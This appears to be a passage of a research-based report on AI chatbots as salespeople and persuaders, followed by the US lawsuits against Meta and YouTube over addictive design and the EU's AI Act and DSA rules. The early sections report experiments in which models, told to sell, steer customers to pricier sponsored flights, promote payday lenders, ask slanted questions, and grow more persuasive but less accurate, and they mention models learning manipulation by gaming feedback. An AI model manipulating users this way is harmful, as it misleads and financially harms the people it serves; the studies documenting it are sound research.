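Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten models with downloadable weights and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $700. They then added one short request to the customer's message.

| What the customer adds | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Same, two OpenAI models |
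|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The absolute figures depend on which language model grades the replies. For the same replies from the open models, the starting rate was 47%, 65% and 71% with three different graders, but it fell to almost nothing with all three.

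The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The most effective request also told the model to choose the cheapest flight, and with the open models that rule alone worked nearly as well. A customer who can state such a rule has already done much of the adviser's work, but someone looking for a holiday novel has no equivalent of "cheapest". She also has to suspect a conflict of interest before she thinks of guarding against it, and most of Salvi's participants didn't suspect one.

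The replication reproduced the payday loan result. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The team counted promotions with a keyword search, so a reply that warned against such loans would count as promotion. They checked 30 replies and estimated this error at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low. The team argues that someone in financial distress is unable to compare offers, and that the model's own safety training is therefore the main protection.

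An assistant can also steer a shopper before it shows any products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives the example of two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair scores 10 out of 10 for comfort, its rival scores 9 for another quality, and both score 6 for battery life. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mainly about the omitted quality truthfully answers "comfort" and gets the sponsored pair. On Li's scale, that pair is worth 0.53 to her, while the rival would have been worth 0.76. The part of the system that makes the recommendation has no information about who the sponsor is. In 40 simulated cases, an explicit instruction to ask such questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. A mild reminder that the platform would benefit did not change any of the choices.

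### What chatbots on sale recommend

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the instruction to sell. The results show what a shop or chatbot company could do, but they are not evidence that OpenAI, Google or anyone else is doing it.

There is less evidence about real products, but it is more reassuring. Emma Lurie and three colleagues used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 ChatGPT advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The team found the advertisements below the answer and separate from its text, as Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) note in *Ads for Agents*. OpenAI thus appears to have kept its promise about layout, but this doesn't show whether money affects the wording of the answer.

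SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that in 96% of placements, the advertiser was not among the sources ChatGPT cited in its answer. Advertisers are therefore unlikely to be simply paying for citations, but an answer can favour a company without citing it. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, also saw advertisements on 28.7% of healthcare prompts, although OpenAI had said in February that advertisements would not be eligible to appear near health topics during its test. This needs an explanation but does not prove a breach, because SE Ranking and OpenAI may define "health" differently, and OpenAI had also said it would expand as its safeguards matured.

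In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions that real people had once put to chatbots and asked each one three times. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person ("my pick") in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT's recommendations also changed when the researchers repeated a question. On average, only 18% of the products named across two answers appeared in both, though different spellings of the same product name account for some of the low overlap.

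The audit did not test whether advertisers influence these picks, and it used ChatGPT logged out, whereas OpenAI tested advertising on logged-in users. But it does show why such influence would be hard to detect. If a brand appeared in 20% of answers before it began to advertise and 25% afterwards, an auditor would need roughly 1,100 answers from each period to have a good chance of detecting the change. The auditor would also have to collect them from the consumer product, because ChatGPT's website and the version OpenAI sells to programmers shared only 12% of their source websites when given identical questions. Experiments that use the programmers' version, as Maier's did, may therefore be poor evidence of what ordinary users see.

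A drop in answer quality would probably not alert users either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of advertisements inside chatbot answers, found that instructing models to advertise lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. OpenAI has reported that advertising had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but trust would also stay the same if users failed to notice a bias.

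Advertisements can also enter an answer without the chatbot company's involvement. An AI agent that shops for a user may call outside tools, and some of these return paid links along with their results. Pouryousef and colleagues found signs of this on only 0.57% of the 101,363 public tool servers they could examine. But just 9.3% of the advertisements carried an explicit label, and the model may leave even that label out of its answer to the user.

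### Where the persuasive power comes from

The best evidence on what makes a chatbot good at selling comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a paper in *Science*, reports on 76,977 British adults who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. When the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible, participants' opinions moved 8.3 points further toward its position than those of people who had no such conversation.

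| Change | Added effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | +3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies, open models | +2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | +0.6 |
| Instruction to offer facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Personal data about the listener | +0.4 |

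A model's size affects how persuasive it is, but less than what developers do with it after its initial training. The method of choosing among drafts used a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change the listener's mind. It rewarded agreement rather than the approval that OpenAI's sycophantic update had rewarded. The method raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, level with the older and far larger GPT-4o. Organisations much smaller than OpenAI can therefore build strongly persuasive models.

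Personal data added surprisingly little in Hackenburg's study, given how often people warn about messages tailored to each voter. With Salvi's booksellers, appeals to the reader's own tastes were among the better predictors of a sale. These findings are compatible because Hackenburg's models received facts such as age, party and initial opinion, whereas a bookseller who links a thriller to one the customer has just praised is answering her request.

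Findings on how AI compares with human persuaders have changed quickly. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites two reviews of earlier trials, which found AI about as persuasive as people. By June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had reported that AI was more persuasive than experts in text conversations. Hackenburg's participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect a month after talking to GPT-4o.

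Telling a model to offer facts and evidence sounds like the most respectable instruction, and it was also the most effective. It worked better than telling the model to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. With that instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the others. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, they found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate. Listeners should be able to examine the reasons they are given, but 25 claims in nine minutes would leave about 22 seconds for each.

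## Courts on addictive design: the American cases against Meta and YouTube

In 2026, American courts began to decide whether technology companies must pay for harm caused by the design of their feeds. Individuals, school districts and most state governments had sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and others, arguing that the companies designed their apps to make young people use them compulsively. OpenAI now faces similar claims about ChatGPT, but the feed cases have gone further and have brought internal documents and expert witnesses into open court.

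### Why the plaintiffs sued over design

Parents whose daughter has seen posts that praise self-starvation usually cannot sue Instagram for carrying them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of material that somebody else provided. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) sets out the usual test. The law protects a company if three conditions all hold: the company runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and another person supplied the material.

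The plaintiffs therefore focus on what the companies made themselves. Other users wrote the posts the daughter saw, but Meta decided to send her a notification at two in the morning and to load another post whenever she reached the end of the last one. Under a claim about those decisions, Meta would have to make its app reasonably safe, as a carmaker must with its cars, but would not have to check what its users write.

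Earlier rulings had made such claims possible. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim that Snapchat's "Speed Filter" and reward system together encouraged dangerous behaviour. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's algorithm promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. Another appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover.

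That reasoning creates a difficulty for both sides. If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, Section 230 does not protect it, but the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, might. If the recommendation only passes on other people's posts, Section 230 might protect it, but the First Amendment argument is weaker.

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, let 2,400 suits proceed but left the Section 230 question open (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). Meta had appealed before trial, and the judges held that they had no jurisdiction at this stage because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*).

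Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that websites of every size will now have to fight long, expensive suits before a court dismisses the claims. She writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The objection is strongest for a small forum, which might settle a weak claim because it cannot afford to defend itself. It is weaker for Meta, which can pay its lawyers and can still raise the defence at trial and in a later appeal.

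### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent (they had failed to take reasonable care) in a suit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury put 70% of the responsibility on Meta. The $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*) is very small for companies of this size, but similar awards in all 2,400 suits before the Ninth Circuit would total $14.4 billion. That figure is only a rough guide to the stakes, because one jury's verdict does not bind another and other plaintiffs may have weaker cases.

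In June the trial judge rejected both companies' requests to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed, disputing the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Neither appeal appears to have been decided by early December.

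Juries do not publish their reasons, so the verdict reveals little about which features harmed the plaintiff or how. The New Mexico case is more informative because a judge had to explain his conclusions in writing.

### What Meta knew about teenagers

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the court split the trial in two. In the first part, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. The court told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. For comparison, about 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in March 2024.

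The jury's verdict was about disclosure, which is a separate question from whether the features manipulate users. Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered the features themselves in the second part of the trial, which he heard without a jury, and ruled on 6 August 2026.

Much of his evidence came from Meta's own research. In May 2020 staff prepared "Teen Fundamentals", a presentation that drew on nearly 80 of the company's product studies. It described approval as a huge reward for teenagers and explained that likes, comments and notifications kept them coming back. One diagram led from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". The presentation also explained that the part of the brain that handles judgment, planning and foresight is unfinished in teenagers, and that their appetite for novelty and reward made them "very vulnerable".

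This evidence comes closer to meeting Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation than anything in the leaked papers on Facebook's anger weight. Meta's staff had identified both a weakness in how teenagers make decisions and a feature that brings teenagers back to the app. But the presentation does not prove that anyone chose the feature to exploit the weakness, since a team trying to protect teenagers would need to know the same things about their brains.

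In another document, from August 2022, Meta's researchers reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use. For 7.4%, these included late-night use that was probably cutting into their sleep. Meta had therefore counted a large group of young users for whom the app seemed to be causing trouble, although the figures do not measure addiction, since a teenager can show some of the behaviours without having a disorder. Witnesses also described a 2018 internal report in which Meta employees called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like".

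A June 2023 presentation about the feed acknowledged that the "engagement terms" in the ranking score had an especially strong influence for teenagers. Teenagers, whom Meta's staff had described as the users least able to resist impulses, therefore had feeds that depended heavily on impulsive behaviour.

### Pollution from a factory

In New Mexico, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. Past cases involved smoke from a junkyard, sewage in the groundwater and a dance hall whose customers left litter and bad smells. The harm has to extend beyond private victims. If a polluter spoils a stream for a hundred landowners, each may have a claim, but the pollution becomes a public nuisance if it kills the fish that everyone has a right to catch.

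Meta argued that a court may order a polluting factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but may not demolish the factory or prevent it from making its product. Biedscheid agreed, and the comparison shaped his ruling. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as its pollution.

Meta also argued that its services were private. The judge answered that the harm had reached public schools, hospitals and the police. Teachers had described pupils who could not stop looking at their phones in class, and the state's education department said that superintendents' complaints were typically about Instagram. The judge also noted that nuisance law doesn't require a connection to land, because New Mexico's highest court allowed the state in 1940 to treat an unqualified person's medical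 practice as a public nuisance.

Other companies were involved too. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Biedscheid accepted that other companies shared the blame, as did poverty, violence and neglect. But he held that Meta was liable if its platforms were a substantial cause of the harm, even if not the main one.

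### The dispute over the science

The most contested factual question in the trial was whether social media damages teenagers' mental health. In New Mexico, the adolescent suicide rate was 31% higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013, and major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled in about a decade. Trends like these are not enough to establish a cause, because many other things changed over the same years.

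The state's most specific estimates came from Zachary Ward, an expert in computational decision science and health science. He concluded that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Among those with any mental health concern, the share was 21%. Together these figures imply that nearly half of the age group had a concern (10% ÷ 0.21 ≈ 48%), so the category must have been broad. His separate estimates covered depression, anxiety, risk factors for suicide and disordered eating, but also sleeping less than eight hours.

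Researchers can calculate such a share by comparing how common depression is among heavy and light users of social media. As a simplified example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers who rarely use social media have symptoms of depression, compared with 300 of 1,000 who use it heavily. The heavy users have 100 extra cases, so 20% of all 500 cases are attributable to heavy use. This assumes that the heavy use came before the depression. If depression leads teenagers to use social media more, the numbers could be the same even if social media caused none of the cases.

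Ward adjusted for the other influences recorded in the state's 2023 student survey and drew on published studies with stronger designs. This reduces the problem, but no adjustment can account for influences the survey did not record. Three of Meta's experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems, and a fourth criticised Ward's analysis.

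Biedscheid sided with the state. He considered the three experts' approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. The psychologist Jean Twenge had testified that most studies following adolescents over time link social media to later depression, and that in experiments, people who cut down or quit become less lonely and depressed. Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist, reported that social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30% of the children her clinic treated.

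Some of his reasons are better than others. Experiments are the best way to test whether depression comes first, because the researchers decide who cuts down on social media. But he also noted that the three experts did not regularly treat patients. That is a poor reason for discounting them, because a psychiatrist sees children who are already ill and cannot observe how they would have done without Instagram.

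The experts were also answering a different question from the judge, namely whether studies had definitively established a causal link. A New Mexico court needs to find only that, on the balance of the evidence, something contributed to the harm and was a significant link in bringing it about. A judge could therefore reasonably find the company liable even if scientists had good reason to consider the causal question open.

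The larger gap in the evidence is how much of the harm comes from design. Ward's estimates covered social media as a whole, including bullying, threats and other experiences teenagers had there. They did not isolate Meta's platforms or measure how much harm would remain if Instagram kept the same posts but dropped autoplay. Experiments in which people give up an app cannot measure that either. To link the harm to design, the judge relied on expert testimony, Meta's research and two advisories from the US Surgeon General. These all make it plausible that features built to increase use will increase harmful use, but none of them estimates by how much.

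### What the judge ordered, and what he left alone

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's $375 million. Of the $567 million, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million for screening young people, and the rest for prevention, referrals and administration, though ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) calls the payment a fine. The state had asked for a 15-year programme. The judge allowed five years, because a longer one would treat harms that do not yet exist, and he made a further reduction because other companies were also responsible.

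His safeguards apply to users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, stop most notifications at night and during school hours, and hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. Adults may not message teenagers they are not already connected to. Meta must also regularly display notices about the platforms' risks and keep its AI chatbots out of romantic or sexual conversations with minors.

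The limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. Among New Mexico's teenagers, the top 1% by time spent on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day, or about 145 hours in a 30-day month. The limit would cut their time by more than a third, but it would not reduce the use of a teenager who sleeps badly because of spending two and a half hours a day on Instagram.

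The judge granted no relief over the design of Meta's algorithms and left autoplay and infinite scrolling in place, although he had found that they helped make the platforms "irresistibly compelling" for many young users.

- **Vagueness.** The state's proposals for the algorithms set goals that nobody could measure objectively.
- **Interference with the business.** Rewriting the algorithms would be like putting the factory into receivership in order to reduce its smoke.
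- **Competition.** YouTube, TikTok and others use the same features, but only Meta was before the court. Removing them from Meta's apps alone could cripple the company.
- **Speech.** Autoplay, scrolling and recommendations determine how users see other people's posts, so an order to change them might violate the First Amendment and Section 230.

The state was partly to blame for the vagueness. Its expert on algorithms, Arvind Narayanan, had told the court that Meta could ask users more often what they truly value, or measure value over a longer period than its usual short experiments cover. If the state had requested specific changes like these, it might have overcome the first objection, though not the others.

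The argument from competition is reasonable when a court has only one defendant. If Instagram alone stopped loading new posts, some teenagers would scroll on TikTok instead. Biedscheid thought only legislatures or regulators could restrict features that the whole industry uses. But his reasoning also means that a harmful feature becomes harder for a court to remove as more companies copy it. The psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley told ABC News that she was disappointed because she thinks these features have been very important in causing problematic use.

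The most serious objection to the lawsuits is the speech argument that design cannot be separated from content. An endless feed would not keep a teenager awake if the posts did not interest her. If scrolling harms her only because of the posts, a claim about scrolling looks like a claim about the posts, and Section 230 should block it.

Biedscheid sorted features by how closely they affect the presentation of content. A notification can wake a child whatever it is about, and often arrives when she isn't using the app. Meta adds a count of likes to a post without altering the post itself. He therefore concluded that he could restrict both, but not autoplay, scrolling or recommendations. The distinction is useful because it identifies changes a court can order without deciding what anyone may say or see.

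The judge's decision has a weakness. He held Meta liable by treating the case as one about features, including scrolling and recommendations, rather than content. But when he chose remedies, he treated orders about scrolling and recommendations as possible interference with publishing. The two positions are compatible if making a company pay for harm interferes less with its publishing than dictating how it displays posts. An appeals court might disagree, and might ask why Section 230 should limit the remedy but not the claim.

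The judge also barred Meta from suggesting teenagers' accounts to adults they do not know. A Meta document from 2019 had reported that 26% of the accounts the company recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers, and the judge considered recommended connections the most serious source of sexual exploitation on the platforms. The ban limits which accounts the algorithm may suggest, but not how it ranks posts.

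Meta has said it will appeal, and it has no deadline for introducing the changes, according to ABC News. If it posts a bond, the five-year period for the safeguards pauses during the appeal. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on an appeal.

### The settlement with 47 states

Twelve days after the New Mexico decision, a larger trial began in a federal court in California. The states accused Meta of driving compulsive use by young people, misleading the public and illegally collecting data from children under 13. Four states were demanding $1.4 trillion, according to Stanciuc. On 26 August, eight days into the trial, Meta and the states announced a settlement.

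Press reports differ on how much Meta would pay because they count different agreements. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta would pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion. Under the main agreement, Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Meta would make the payments over ten years.

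*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the changes Meta agreed to make. They go further than the New Mexico order in several respects.

| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | Settlement with 47 states |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
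| Access at night | No block | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Mostly banned from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | Off by default at the same times |
| Number of likes | Hidden, unless a parent agrees to show it | Never shown |
| Personalised ranking | Unchanged | Teenagers may choose a feed without it |
| Checks on Meta | Reports from Meta every six months | An independent auditor |

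The settlement also sets stricter limits that take effect only if other platforms accept similar terms. The daily limit then falls to one hour, and the night block expands to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This way, Meta does not have to impose the strictest limits while its rivals impose none.

Most of the terms restrict when and for how long teenagers use the apps. They do not change the ranking score, so a teenager's two hours could still consist of the posts most likely to provoke a reaction. The feed without personalisation is the exception, but teenagers get it only if they choose it in the settings.

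Florida refused to join the settlement. Its attorney general called the payments "peanuts" compared with the harm, Newsday reports. New Mexico, which had already won its own case, is also outside the agreement. The settlement does not directly affect the thousands of suits by individuals and school districts (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026). It also ended the trial before the court could rule on whether Meta's design had harmed anyone, so the terms Meta accepted are not evidence of what it did.

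The agreement still needed a judge's approval when California announced it. PPC Land treats the judgment as having taken effect that same day, 26 August.

### Whether a feed is speech

Biedscheid would not restrict personalised ranking, but a California law, SB 976, does. It prohibits platforms from using algorithms to recommend posts to minors without their parents' consent (MediaPost's *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says*, 2026). Google, TikTok and Meta asked a federal judge to block the law. In early August 2026 he refused, finding that they had failed to show a violation of their First Amendment rights (Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*).

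The companies' argument has a respectable basis. A newspaper editor exercises free speech by choosing which stories go on the front page, even if other people wrote them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to platforms that choose and arrange posts according to their own standards. But the Court did not decide whether that reasoning covers feeds that respond only to how users behave.

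The California judge put personalised feeds for minors in that undecided category. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge described such a feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests, and so not as the company's speech. Unlike an editor's selections, a feed built by predicting clicks may not reflect any view about what readers ought to know.

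Facebook's choice of weights must have shaped its feed, because when the company stopped counting angry reactions, people saw less misinformation although they behaved as before. A feed is therefore not simply a mirror of its users' behavior.

The more a feed depends on the companies' choices, the stronger their claim that it is speech, but the harder it is for them to blame users for what appears in it. A company's choice of ranking weights also doesn't necessarily express anything. Facebook, for example, gave posts points for angry reactions, but not to tell users that anger was good. A platform that ranked posts to promote its owner's politics would have a stronger claim to protection as speech than one that ranked them to lengthen visits.

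Writing for the EFF, Mackey (2026) argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that the law violates teenagers' own free speech rights by stopping them from receiving recommended posts from other users unless their parents agree. This argument does not depend on whether Meta is speaking, because the posts are the speech of the users who wrote them.

Requiring parental consent would most burden teenagers who cannot safely ask for it. Biedscheid himself found that social media helps members of marginalised groups find one another, especially when they have no supportive community nearby. A gay teenager with hostile parents might discover such a group through a recommendation, but he would now need his parents' permission to receive that recommendation. Defenders of California's law can reply that it removes no posts and that he can still search for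 the group. This only partly answers the objection, because he would have to know what to look for.

Later in August, the platforms were still trying to block the law. MediaPost's *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responded that the law served the state's "paramount interest" in children's health. How much weight a court gives that interest will depend partly on the disputed science, and on whether personalised ranking causes enough of the harm to justify restricting it.

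## The European Union's rules on manipulative AI and addictive feeds

While American courts are deciding case by case whether a feed's design has harmed someone, the European Union has written general rules in advance. Its AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online platforms design their interfaces and recommenders. In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with addictive features more directly.

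### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 lists practices that no company may use in the EU. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaches them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 4 February, the Commission adopted guidelines on the prohibitions, but they are not binding, so a court may interpret the law differently (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*).

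Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the article's conditions are cumulative, so it prohibits a system only if the system meets all of them.

To be banned, a system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, such as an image flashed too briefly to notice. A manipulative technique exploits biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make people easier to influence, and a deceptive one relies on false or misleading information. The Commission's first draft covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed for the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without them, the ban would not have covered nearly any of the systems that researchers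 have tested, since users could see the posts and read the sales pitches.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says the guidelines appear to require that the developer or deployer intend to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. The Act supports the second reading, since it covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and its preamble states that a company need not have intended significant harm. The guidelines also note that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback, as the simulated therapists that encouraged gambling did.

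The technique must also materially distort behaviour, meaning that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission borrows much of its interpretation from consumer law, where a slight influence on a shopper is not enough.

Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, its seriousness depends partly on how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the people affected are. According to the preamble, harm may build up over time.

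Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but the system doesn't have to use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. One of the Commission's examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Loneliness and a gambling habit are not listed vulnerabilities, so a lonely adult with a comfortable income would usually have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

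### A video feed and a loan chatbot

Suppose the app that kept a woman from her laundry ranks clips by expected watch time and plays the next one automatically. Now suppose it learns that people who have recently searched for diets watch longest when it shows them extreme weight-loss videos after midnight. The company's own researchers report that some of these users have stopped eating properly, but the company doesn't change the system.

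A sales chatbot can be tested in the same way. If it works openly for a lender, states the interest rate correctly and argues for the loan, its persuasion is lawful, however effective. But suppose the lender tells it to invent a ten-minute deadline whenever a customer hesitates, and a customer behind on her rent borrows €1,000 for a year at 200% simple interest. At the end of the year she owes €3,000. Suppose also that a shop uses the same false deadline to sell a €30 kettle.

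| System | Banned technique | Material distortion | Significant harm | Prohibited by Article 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranked by watch time | Doubtful | Possible | No | No |
| Feed that shows extreme diets to people at risk | Probably | Likely, but hard to prove | Yes | Probably |
| Kettle chatbot with a false deadline | Yes | Yes, if the deadline decided the sale | No | No |
| Loan chatbot with a false deadline | Yes | Yes, if the deadline decided the sale | Yes | Yes |

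If the users at risk were 14 years old, the feed could also breach Article 5(1)(b) because of their age. The loan chatbot could breach it because of the customer's economic situation, even without the false deadline. The AI Act does not ban the kettle chatbot, but consumer law already bans false deadlines. The Act's ban therefore adds to ordinary consumer protection for the worst cases.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

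Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their ability to choose freely, even if no significant harm results. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the article excludes practices already covered by EU consumer law or data protection law. The article also applies only to platforms, so it does not cover a lender's chatbot on the lender's own website.

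Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Under Article 34, they must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to children and to users' mental well-being. Under Article 35, they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the analysis of personal data to predict a user's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows would qualify.

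### The case against TikTok

The Commission is using the DSA's duties on risk to challenge TikTok's design. On 6 February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations breached the act. It was concerned that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". It could be fined up to 6% of parent company ByteDance's worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

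The European Commission issued more preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and on 6 November, on the ranking. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more similar videos TikTok recommends, even when they are about sadness, isolation or body image. Pressing "Not interested" under a weight-loss video may not stop others from appearing, according to *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* (Loupia, 2026).

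Officials described the November finding as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a large platform's engagement-based recommender. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) adds that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but that investigators thought it had neither analysed them properly nor set up adequate safeguards. The Commission has to show that TikTok assessed the risk badly or did too little about it, not that the feed made any particular user ill. This is much easier than what the plaintiffs in American courts have to prove.

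This approach makes it less clear what TikTok should do instead. Almost every recommender shows people more of what they watch, which works well for someone who has just taken up pottery. A platform could keep personalisation but limit repetition on sensitive subjects, much as re-ranking already stops one creator from filling a feed. Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, wants binding design rules for the whole industry. She cites two Amnesty International studies of how TikTok can lead children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content.

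The findings are all preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and respond, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final decision by early December.

### The Dutch ruling on Meta's feeds

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, enforced the right to a feed without profiling by suing Meta shortly before the Dutch general election of October 2025. Facebook and Instagram did offer such feeds, but users had trouble finding them, and the apps went back to the personalised feed when reopened.

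On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom in an urgent procedure. It held that a choice that does not last defeats the DSA's purpose of giving users real control. Meta had two weeks to make the option easy to reach and to keep the user's choice in place, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal, and that the Commission and EU regulators should deal with such questions instead of national courts.

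The penalty would have reached its maximum after fifty days, and that maximum is a small sum for Meta. The company also had a reason to resist, because people used Facebook and Instagram less with a chronological feed in the 2020 election experiment. The ruling gives users more control, but they will not always see better content, since the chronological feed also showed more content from untrustworthy sources.

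### The Digital Fairness Act in December 2026

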